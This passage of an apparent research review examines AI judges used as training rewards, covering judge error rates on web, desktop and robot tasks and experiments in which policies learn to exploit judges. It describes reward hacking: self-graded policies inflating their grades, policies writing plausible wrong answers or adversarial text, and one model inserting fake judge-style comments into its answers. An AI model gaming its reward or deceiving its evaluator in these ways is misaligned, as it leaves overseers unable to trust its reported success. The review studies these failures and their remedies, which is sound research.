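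Long attempts are harder to judge from a few images. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's rules, the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on attempts of more than 16 steps. The last five screenshots often did not show whether the agent had completed the earlier parts of the task.

### Robot video

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) combines 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and keeps each source's success labels. About three-quarters of the failures were neither staged nor edited. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of 13 judges, with a mean balanced accuracy of 77%.

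Accuracy depended mainly on what the judge had to see. Judges did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but poorly when it depended on contact. On a set of assembly tasks, the judges averaged 52%, and none exceeded 60%. The gap between a peg and the bottom of its socket may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the decisive region corrected 223 of Gemini's verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, which raised its balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. If games are similar, a VLM should easily see that the campfire agent has reached the beach, but may struggle to tell whether a small fire is burning.

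Specialized training did not reliably help. All five judges that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures scored below every general VLM except the smallest. Two of them labeled almost every video a failure.

Judges score much higher on narrower tests. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 attempts by one model of robot arm. In *TOPReward* (2026), the judge scored a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time, on 279 attempts from one dataset. A designer who trains only one kind of arm may not need a judge that works on others, but the judge must still work in the situations that training leads the arm into. A judge that ranks attempts well also still needs a threshold for success, as SIMA 2's judge did.

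Models that judge robot attempts can be too lenient or too strict. Navasardyan and colleagues examined the written reasoning of one model, Gemma 4, and found a bias towards judging attempts successful when the evidence was ambiguous. *OSCAR* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for GPT-5, which accepted 5 of 50 failed attempts but rejected 17 of 50 successful ones. A judge this strict gives a weak policy fewer false rewards, but it also withholds reward from about a third of the policy's successes.

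The prompt can cause errors too. *WorldGym* (2025) instructed GPT-4o to ignore an object's identity when the video was too blurred to show it. Under that rule, a robot that puts the wrong object in a basket counts as successful if the video is blurred enough, so a judge can follow the prompt and still reward something other than the intended goal.

### Partial success and the order of steps

A score with several levels could give partial reward for an unfinished task, but VLMs often choose the wrong level. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and only 2 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

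Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of five kinds of robot. They paired situations that a judge should score differently, such as a movement that achieves its effect and one that does not, or a result that lasts and one that the robot later undoes. The best final scores were accurate enough to rank whole attempts, but scores given during an attempt followed its general course more closely than the state of the task. One model, built to compare the scene before and after a movement, detected fewer than half of the moments when the robot lost progress.

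This weakness affects rewards for progress. A robot that drops its object near the end of an attempt should lose reward, but a judge that mainly follows the course of the attempt may keep raising the score. A common test checks only whether scores rise through recordings of successful demonstrations. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that increases with time passes this test.

Correct steps done in the wrong order are harder to test for. If a robot should wash a cup before putting it on a shelf, a judge cannot tell from a clean-looking cup on the shelf whether the robot washed it first. The judge needs the whole video and must know which order the task requires. Neither FailBench nor OSReward counts these mistakes separately, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a judge would catch them.

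### Do judges favour their own attempts?

To test fairly whether a judge favours its own model, researchers need the true outcomes, so that they can compare how much the judge overrates that model with how much it overrates others. Giving its own model the highest marks doesn't prove bias, because that model may have done the best work. An inflated self-grade, like the one Africa and Ting measured with text, isn't enough either, because a judge that grades every model generously would also produce one.

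AgentRewardBench allows this comparison because GPT-4o judged attempts by four agents, including one that used GPT-4o itself. The judge saw a text description of the final page. The table gives the judge-truth gap for three sets of web tasks, one per column, with the experts' labels as the truth.

| Judge-truth gap (percentage points) | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own attempts | +7.7 | +11.9 | −6.9 |
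| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +9.0 | +6.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +19.3 | +13.1 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | +5.2 | not tested | −3.4 |

GPT-4o overrated Qwen2.5-VL's attempts more than its own on all three sets. On WebArena, it accepted 52.6% of Qwen's attempts and 50.0% of its own, although the experts found that Qwen had succeeded in 33.3% and GPT-4o in 42.3%. These figures show no consistent favouritism towards its own attempts, but they cover only one judge and fewer than 100 attempts per agent on each set.

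A model can be a bad judge of its own work without favouring it. For example, a model that mistakes a grey "save" icon for proof that a file is saved will stop too early as an agent and then accept the attempt as a judge. It would also accept another agent's attempt that failed in this way, but its own attempts would contain this failure more often.

Choosing a judge from another company may not remove such shared mistakes. On OSReward, judges from the same model family agreed only slightly more than judges from different families (0.73 versus 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A majority vote of the three best judges scored only about one point higher than the best judge alone. At least one judge was right on 99% of attempts, but the majority vote could not show which one. On FailBench's robot videos, a three-judge vote gained only about two points.

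### Empty answers and missing evidence

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges sometimes accepted a lone punctuation mark, or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it, as a correct answer. The experiments used only text, and the judges had the correct answer for comparison. When the researchers trained a judge on similar non-answers labelled as wrong, it rejected almost all of them.

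Blank answers are easy to filter out, but the hard cases in OSReward show that newer judges still accept unfinished work that ends with a confident claim of success. Video judges have a related problem when the camera misses the decisive moment. None of the judges Liang and colleagues tested signalled that the view they needed was missing. A judge that must always give a score may therefore reward a robot for an outcome the video doesn't show. Designers could let the judge answer "cannot tell", but they would then have to decide how much to reward that answer.

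### Failures that training makes more common

The agents in these tests had not trained on the verdicts of the judges being tested. Using a judge's verdicts as rewards makes the kinds of failure it accepts more common, so the error rate measured before training may no longer apply.

OSReward gives an idea of how large the change could be. Of its 579 failures, 198 are in the hard subset. The published error rates imply that Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted about 60 of those and about 4 of the other 381. If a policy's failures shifted from this mix to only hard ones, the judge's false-positive rate would rise from 11% to 30%, even if the judge and the policy's success rate stayed the same. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, it would rise from 40% to 92%.

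This contrast is unusually sharp because the hard subset was meant to be deceptive. But training on a judge's verdicts also selects for deceptive failures and can keep producing new ones, so even 30% is not an upper limit for Claude Opus 4.8.

Liang and colleagues argue that the accuracy a judge needs depends on how designers use it. A judge that picks the best of ten recorded attempts has only ten chances to make a mistake, while a judge used in a training run may have tens of thousands, on attempts shaped by its earlier verdicts. Testing a judge on recorded attempts can show that it is already unreliable and reveal some of its weaknesses, but predicting which weakness a policy will exploit requires the training experiments in the next section.

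Designers can partly overcome this limit by labelling new attempts as training proceeds and testing the judge again. Labelling and checking the OSReward attempts took about 800 hours. At that rate, each new sample of 100 attempts would need about 80 hours of human work.

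## Training experiments with a model's verdict as the reward

The best-controlled experiments that train a policy on a model's verdict use only text. Their policies solve mathematics problems, answer trivia questions or write short summaries. These experiments matter for VLM agents because most of the tasks have an answer key, which researchers can hide from the policy and use only to measure accuracy. They can then see exactly when the reward rises but accuracy does not. SIMA 2's scores on its fixed tasks had no second measurement of this kind to compare them with.

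### A policy that writes its own grade

A policy has the most control over its reward when it writes the grade itself. Africa and Ting gave their two models three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote an answer and then graded it. In one version, the grade was the reward. In another, the policy graded its answer in response to the same prompt, but an outside measure set the reward. Any difference in grades between these two versions therefore comes from using the grades as the reward.

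Grade inflation was largest on summaries, but it also occurred on film reviews, an easier task. When the grades were not used as the reward, the policies graded their film reviews and arithmetic about right or slightly too low. When the grades became the reward, they exceeded accuracy on film reviews by about 20 percentage points.

The results for summaries are harder to interpret. A good summary worded differently from the reference text overlaps little with it, so part of the apparent overconfidence arises because the model's grades and the overlap scores are on different scales. Overlap was also lower when the policy graded itself than when it was trained on an outside reward, which is better evidence that it neglected the task.

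This experiment trained the policy on both its answer and the text of the grade, so the policy only had to learn to write a high number. Training the policy on just its answers avoids this, because it must then write answers that its judge accepts to raise its reward.

### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou tested a model's own verdict as the reward on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with Qwen3 4B as the main policy. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without an answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. On 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs, the share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The difference between the two, called the judge-truth gap, was 0.74 after training.

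A control run used the same data and training method but replaced the judge with the answer key. The gap did not change, and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out but had incorrect arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers it had accepted before training, so the policy had not learned to pad its answers.

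The 20% accuracy is very low for this model because Zhou made it answer in a fixed format without its usual reasoning, to leave plenty of wrong answers for training to work on. With normal reasoning, policies started at 76–88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers, though in one of these runs the judge still accepted 54% of them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the policy started at 89% and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

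The gap of 0.74 therefore applies to a policy that fails most of the time. That failure rate is artificial for a language model doing school mathematics but normal for an agent new to a game.

Whether the policy exploited the judge also depended on the random seed. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in seed. In three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no gain in accuracy. In the other two, it did not rise. A single training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to use.

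### Answers that convince other judges

If the policy had only learned one judge's quirks, a different judge should reject its answers. Zhou had other models judge the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The table shows one of the three runs.

| Wrong answers accepted (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge used in training | 65 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
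| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44 | 55 |

Every judge, including a larger model and two from other companies, accepted more wrong answers than before. Requiring three judges to agree removed many errors, but the share of wrong answers that passed still rose, reaching an average of 65% across all three runs.

When Zhou used the panel as the reward, training the policy to satisfy all three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. The model of a shared plausibility signal predicts this pattern.

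Approval from a much stronger judge can mislead in the same way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the gold standard for tasks without an answer key, and trained smaller judges on its preferences. Policies readily hacked the judges that did not reason before giving a verdict. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with gpt-oss-120b, but did so by writing adversarial answers, which also deceived the judges of a popular benchmark.

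### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that the judge's false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, rather than just being told to solve the problem. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. The test covered 128 questions, so 1.2% means it accepted about one wrong answer. In a larger test, the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the policy's answers, and again accepted about 1% of wrong answers, along with 97% of correct ones.

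The remedy also prevented the inflation during training. When Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem blind, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. However, the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same after two rounds with this reward.

An experiment on programming problems confirmed that the judge must be able to solve the task. Zhou let a judge choose among 16 programs for each problem, without any training, and then ran unit tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution before choosing, its gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

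In the mathematics experiment, the judge and the policy were the same model, but the policy was restricted to short answers. The judge could solve most of the problems that the policy got wrong, so a designer could use its written answers as an answer key and train on them directly. The remedy therefore works best on tasks where a judge is least needed, and it helps less on tasks that the judge cannot do itself.

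### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Zhou's policies mostly had judges of equal ability. When the judge is a separate model, designers have to decide how capable it must be. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, which suggests that the judge's ability relative to the policy matters. Another view is that the judge's own ability matters, regardless of the policy it is judging.

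*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared the two views using 12 policy-judge pairs. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges were frozen models with 0.6 to 8 billion. Wang trained each policy with GRPO on GSM8K for 150 to 250 steps. The judge received the problem and the solution, along with a question about whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no".

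Wang measured a judge's skill before training as the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (its AUC). The depth of hacking compares the false-positive rate late in training with the rate at the start:

depth = (later rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

A depth of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers as often as before, and 1 means it accepts all of them. The table shows the six pairs in which the judge was also a Qwen2.5 model.

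| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Depth of hacking | Steps to reach a depth of 0.5 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 19 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 26 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | not reached in 3 of 4 runs | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.97 | 21 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 37 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
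| 1.5B | 7B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 90 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. More skilled judges tended to do better, ending at lower depths. Size was a poor substitute for measuring skill, because judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, depending on which company made them.

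Wang chose two comparisons in advance to separate the effect of a judge's skill from that of its lead over the policy. The 3B judge has a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge has over the 1.5B policy. If the lead determined how long a judge lasts, the 3B judge should have taken longer to reach a depth of 0.5, but it took 26 steps and the 7B judge took 90. In the other comparison, the judge with the larger lead also reached that depth sooner, after 19 steps rather than 37. Both results favour the judge's own skill over its lead as the explanation.

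The 12 pairs don't settle the question because they share judges and policies, and Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically, either for the depth of hacking or for its speed. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the test problems compared with the policy's 61%, so the experiment hardly tested a judge weaker than the policy. Wang also tried another measurement on three new judges to see whether it predicted hacking better than AUC. It did not, but three judges are too few to rule it out.

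#### What the policies learned

None of the 12 pairs gained more than 4 points in average accuracy on held-out problems at any time during training. To test whether the judge was the cause, Wang repeated the training with true rewards from the answer key. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason it had not improved before. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Because even a perfect reward did not detectably help that policy, its flat accuracy under a judge is little evidence about judges.

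In 11 of the 12 pairs, the share of correct answers among those sampled for training rose at first, sometimes from 0.22 to more than 0.40. Wang checked four of these pairs after 50 steps and found mostly sharpening, meaning that the policy had become more likely to give answers it already rated as likely. With the 3B judge, for instance, the 1.5B policy's randomly sampled answers became 23 points more accurate. When it always chose its most likely next word, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could again be chance, because many of the answers it gave this way were already correct before training. True rewards also produced this early sharpening, so it is not a sign of hacking.

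The accepted errors looked ordinary, so a filter for strange-looking answers would have caught few of them. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. Among 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang and an AI assistant read, 127 had errors in the problem setup and 54 had errors in the arithmetic.

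### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge usually has several flaws, and testing it shows how often it accepts each kind of bad answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also looked at how often the policy produces each kind. It studied 14 kinds of non-answer, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a fake system message. The judges accepted some of these strings on most problems, even though they were given the correct answers.

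Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two rates a flaw's exposure, and express it as the number of rewarded examples per training step:

exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose the campfire agent makes 256 attempts per step. In 2% of them it ends up facing a sunset, which the judge accepts 60% of the time. In 0.5% it holds a torch in front of the logs, which the judge accepts 90% of the time.

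sunset: 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1

torch: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2

The judge's flaw with the torch is worse, but the sunset produces more than twice as many rewards at the start, so training should reinforce the sunset first.

#### Planting the flaws

The policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, almost never produced such non-answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues found 19 in about 175,000 answers, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore added non-answers before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with each kind of non-answer replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them. Across three versions, each kind appeared at all three rates, so its rate did not depend on how often judges accepted it.

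They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 runs with seven judges. They counted a flaw as exploited once its accepted non-answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points as a share of the policy's test answers and stayed there at the next test. In all 12 runs where this happened, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. Ranking flaws by the judge's false-positive rate alone would have identified that flaw in six runs, and ranking them by the policy's own rate alone would have done so in two. The three runs without planted flaws ended with no exploitation.

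Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before further training. In six runs they planted only two flaws, chosen so that exposure and a single rate gave different predictions about which would be exploited. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, because a flaw first needed a few hundred rewarded examples. In four other runs, a rule blocked one flaw, and the prediction was correct in three. When the rule blocked the flaw that had originally dominated, exploitation of another began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

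The false-positive rate alone was a good predictor of whether a flaw would be exploited at all. Ranking flaws by that rate put an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Exposure is most useful when a judge has several bad flaws and designers need to know which to fix first.

The first flaw does not always last. In six runs, another flaw took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In the campfire example, once almost every attempt shows a sunset, the average reward is about 0.6. An occasional torch earns 0.9 on average, so training shifts to the torch, unless the agent has stopped producing it.

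#### Why hard tasks are more dangerous

Lyu and colleagues trained models on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched comparisons, a flaw became dominant on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and it never became dominant on only the easy ones.

The cause is how GRPO compares attempts. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer counts

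√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives an accepted answer a weight of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, for a weight of 0.7. An accepted non-answer on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so it changes the policy about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem.

Policies that usually fail therefore learn more from each mistaken verdict, in addition to giving the judge more failures to accept. Designers could estimate an agent's exposure to the judge's flaws in an unfamiliar game by counting sunsets and torches in its first few hundred attempts, but only for flaws they already know to look for. Lyu and colleagues planted the flaws in their experiment, so it shows what makes a policy exploit a flaw but not how often policies find one on their own.

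### When errors spread to new questions

A wrong verdict does more damage if it also changes how the policy behaves on tasks absent from training. Yue and Vance (2026) examined this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The policies answered short trivia questions or said "I don't know". They received 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

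A grader's errors about individual answers hardly spread to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After the policy was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance.

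Training on correct verdicts generalized just as little. With the answer key or the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, training corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Trivia may be an extreme case, since knowing one capital city doesn't help anyone work out another, whereas an agent that learns to light a fire in one valley can use that skill in the next.

Zhou's result looks different, because the judge there also accepted more wrong answers to new questions. Answer length may explain the difference. Zhou's policy wrote out its working, and a convincing way of presenting working can carry over to any problem, but a trivia answer of a few words is too short for that. Yue and Vance's own data fit this explanation, because when a grader rewarded long answers, the policy's answers to new questions grew longer in all eight runs.

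#### Twelve verdicts

Errors about a whole category spread widely. At their default setting, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies rarely learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted an answer only if it gave it at least a 98% chance of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance.

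The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of the 12. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, that it had answered correctly before training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

To check that so few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only those 12. The list was no stricter overall than the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. In a similar test with a stricter list, rejecting four of the 12 raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

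When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama could still correctly name about 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. The usual statistics would not have revealed the loss, because the strict judges changed which questions the policies refused but did not make them refuse more overall than a grader that rejected answers at random did.

Taking a majority vote of five judges did not help. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they knew. Judges from different companies tend to reject the same correct answers, just as Zhou's judges tended to accept the same wrong ones.

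Something similar could happen to an agent that is allowed to give up. If its judge often rejects fires lit at night because the video is dark, the agent might stop trying after sunset, even though it can still light a fire then. A success rate averaged over all tasks could hide this, so designers would have to measure success separately for each kind of task.

#### The policy's own vote

Yue and Vance then removed the judge. Before training, they had the policy answer each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct; otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. These votes stayed fixed during training, whereas some mathematics experiments recompute majority votes as the policy changes.

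On new questions scored against the correct answers, policies trained on their own votes averaged only 0.2 points out of 100 less than policies trained with the answer key. They refused to answer for only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. Voting avoids the judge's blind spot because it involves no separate judgment about a category. If the policy reliably names a capital, the vote rewards it for doing so.

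The method depends on the policy's confidence roughly tracking its accuracy. On one of the three question sets, Qwen was so overconfident that about 29 of its 32 answers had to agree before the shared answer was right half the time. With the cutoff at 20, it scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Raising the cutoff to 27 removed the difference, but finding the right cutoff requires a sample of questions with known answers. The vote also teaches a policy only when to answer. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge gave scores 2 points higher on average, so a judge with better knowledge still helped somewhat.

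### Small models and short runs

All five of these projects trained fairly small policies, and none for very long.

| | Policy size (parameters) | Length of training | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Ting | 7–8 billion | 500 rounds | the policy's own grades |
| Zhou | 1.7–14 billion | usually 2 rounds of self-play | mostly the policy's own verdicts |
| Wang | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 150–250 steps | separate frozen judges |
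| Lyu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 300 steps | judges that saw the correct answer |
| Yue and Vance | 7–8 billion | 120 steps | judges, answer keys, fixed verdicts and votes |

Short runs can make a judge look better or worse than it is. A run may end before the policy finds a flaw in the judge. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy began exploiting a second flaw 130 steps after the first. A run may also end before the policy has learned much, as with Wang's smaller policy, which did not detectably improve even with true rewards. Small policies also had little to gain from a judge, so larger ones may not show the same flat accuracy.

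Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this at a larger scale. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. This time accuracy did improve at first, from slightly below 67% to a peak of 72.6%. That was more than half of the gain from training with true rewards, which raised accuracy to 77.3%. Accuracy then fell while the judge's reward kept rising.

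The larger policy also learned to insert comments into its answers that looked like the judge's own remarks, which Wang's small policies had not done. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the policy exploited the judge sooner.

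The small experiments therefore seem to understate how much a model can learn from a judge, but not the danger of training too long. Stopping when performance peaked would have avoided most of the damage, but Kenton and colleagues needed the correct answers to identify the peak.

They added a critic to try to make the timing matter less. The same policy also learned to argue against its own solutions, and received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The final version limited the critic to 150 words.

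## Training experiments with agreement or confidence as the reward

A program computes agreement and confidence rewards directly from the policy's outputs. No model judges the answers, so the policy cannot increase its reward by persuading a judge. Both rewards can still rise while the answers get worse. All the experiments below used only text, mostly mathematics problems.

### Counting votes and measuring confidence

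A majority-vote reward compares the final answers from several attempts at one problem:

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

Self-certainty scores each attempt separately. It uses the household robot's formula, but covers the language model's whole vocabulary of V tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 20 actions, and averages the result over the text:

self-certainty = average over positions of [−(1/V) × Σ log(V × probability of token i)]

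The score depends only on confidence, so a fluent wrong solution can score as high as a correct one.

### Gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by rewarding answers that matched the majority vote over 32 attempts per problem. They used three training sets and tested the model on contest problems from outside them. With two of the sets, its best test accuracy matched the best it reached when trained with the answer key. With all three, its peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy.

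The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with the answer key, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The collapsed policy earned full reward by writing almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

He et al. tested whether a different reward or better settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority voting, self-certainty and three other confidence rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

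The rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. A reward equal to the probability of the whole text made answers very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low average uncertainty made the policy repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in programming, where four confidence rewards helped early in training but later risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

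### Which models stay stable

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 1,024 training problems. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training had included a large amount of extra mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science problems, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as the final answer to unrelated problems, including one about a sugar solution where its working had reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, after about 200 steps even for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

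A model's earlier training may matter more than its family. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This version improved with majority voting, but a version trained on the same text and then on solutions without the reasoning did not.

Better preparation probably helps partly by making more of the votes correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with problem difficulty, and more problems are difficult for a poorly prepared model.

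### Small and large training sets

The number of training problems also affects stability. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. The policy stayed stable with subsets of 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The difference between 32 and 512 held across three random seeds.

The small sets were safe even when the votes were wrong. He et al. also trained a policy on 32 problems for which the starting model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers matched the answer key, yet the policy's accuracy on other contest problems had risen. They suggest that a policy can memorise a few answers without changing much elsewhere. The KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how much a policy's probabilities have changed, was 0.057 for the policy trained on 32 problems and about twice that for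 the one trained on 512. Shafayat et al. add that votes on a small set soon become unanimous, and then the updates stop.

Training on a small set of problems can still be unstable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, a contest with only 30 problems. Nearly all the votes were wrong throughout, but the answers still became almost unanimous, and accuracy fell to zero. Collecting more attempts per vote makes the result less random, but it does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

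### Collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues also used a model's time to collapse to predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards come from an answer key. They trained seven models with majority voting and counted a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards matched those from the answer key. The models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training with the answer key. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with the answer key.

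He et al. say the test needs no correct answers. But they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the answer key, so designers would need either a key or another sign of collapse. Seven models from three families are also too few to separate the effect of a model's knowledge from other differences between families.

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding the expression is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. Training on the policy's own verdicts led to higher accuracy on Countdown than training on a confidence reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy exploited them, but their accuracy later recovered, and the policy's true success rate kept rising.

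This result is encouraging for tasks that are easy to check, but the comparison was generous because it used one of the two rewards that had led to repetition, rather than majority voting or self-certainty. The verdicts also depended on the prompt's wording. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

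### Wrong votes can still improve the policy

Training with votes works well at first, which would be hard to explain if each wrong vote only taught the policy a wrong answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang, in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, looked for the explanation in the weight updates. For each answer, they computed the change to the model's weights that would make that answer more likely. They could then calculate the update the votes would produce and the update the answer key would produce for the same set of answers.

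They compared the directions of two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Even two updates from the answer key differ if they come from different problems. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into halves, compared updates across the halves, and corrected for the noise that comes from the choice of problems:

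corrected agreement = (votes vs key) / √[(key vs key) × (votes vs votes)]

| Model | Key vs key | Votes vs key | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
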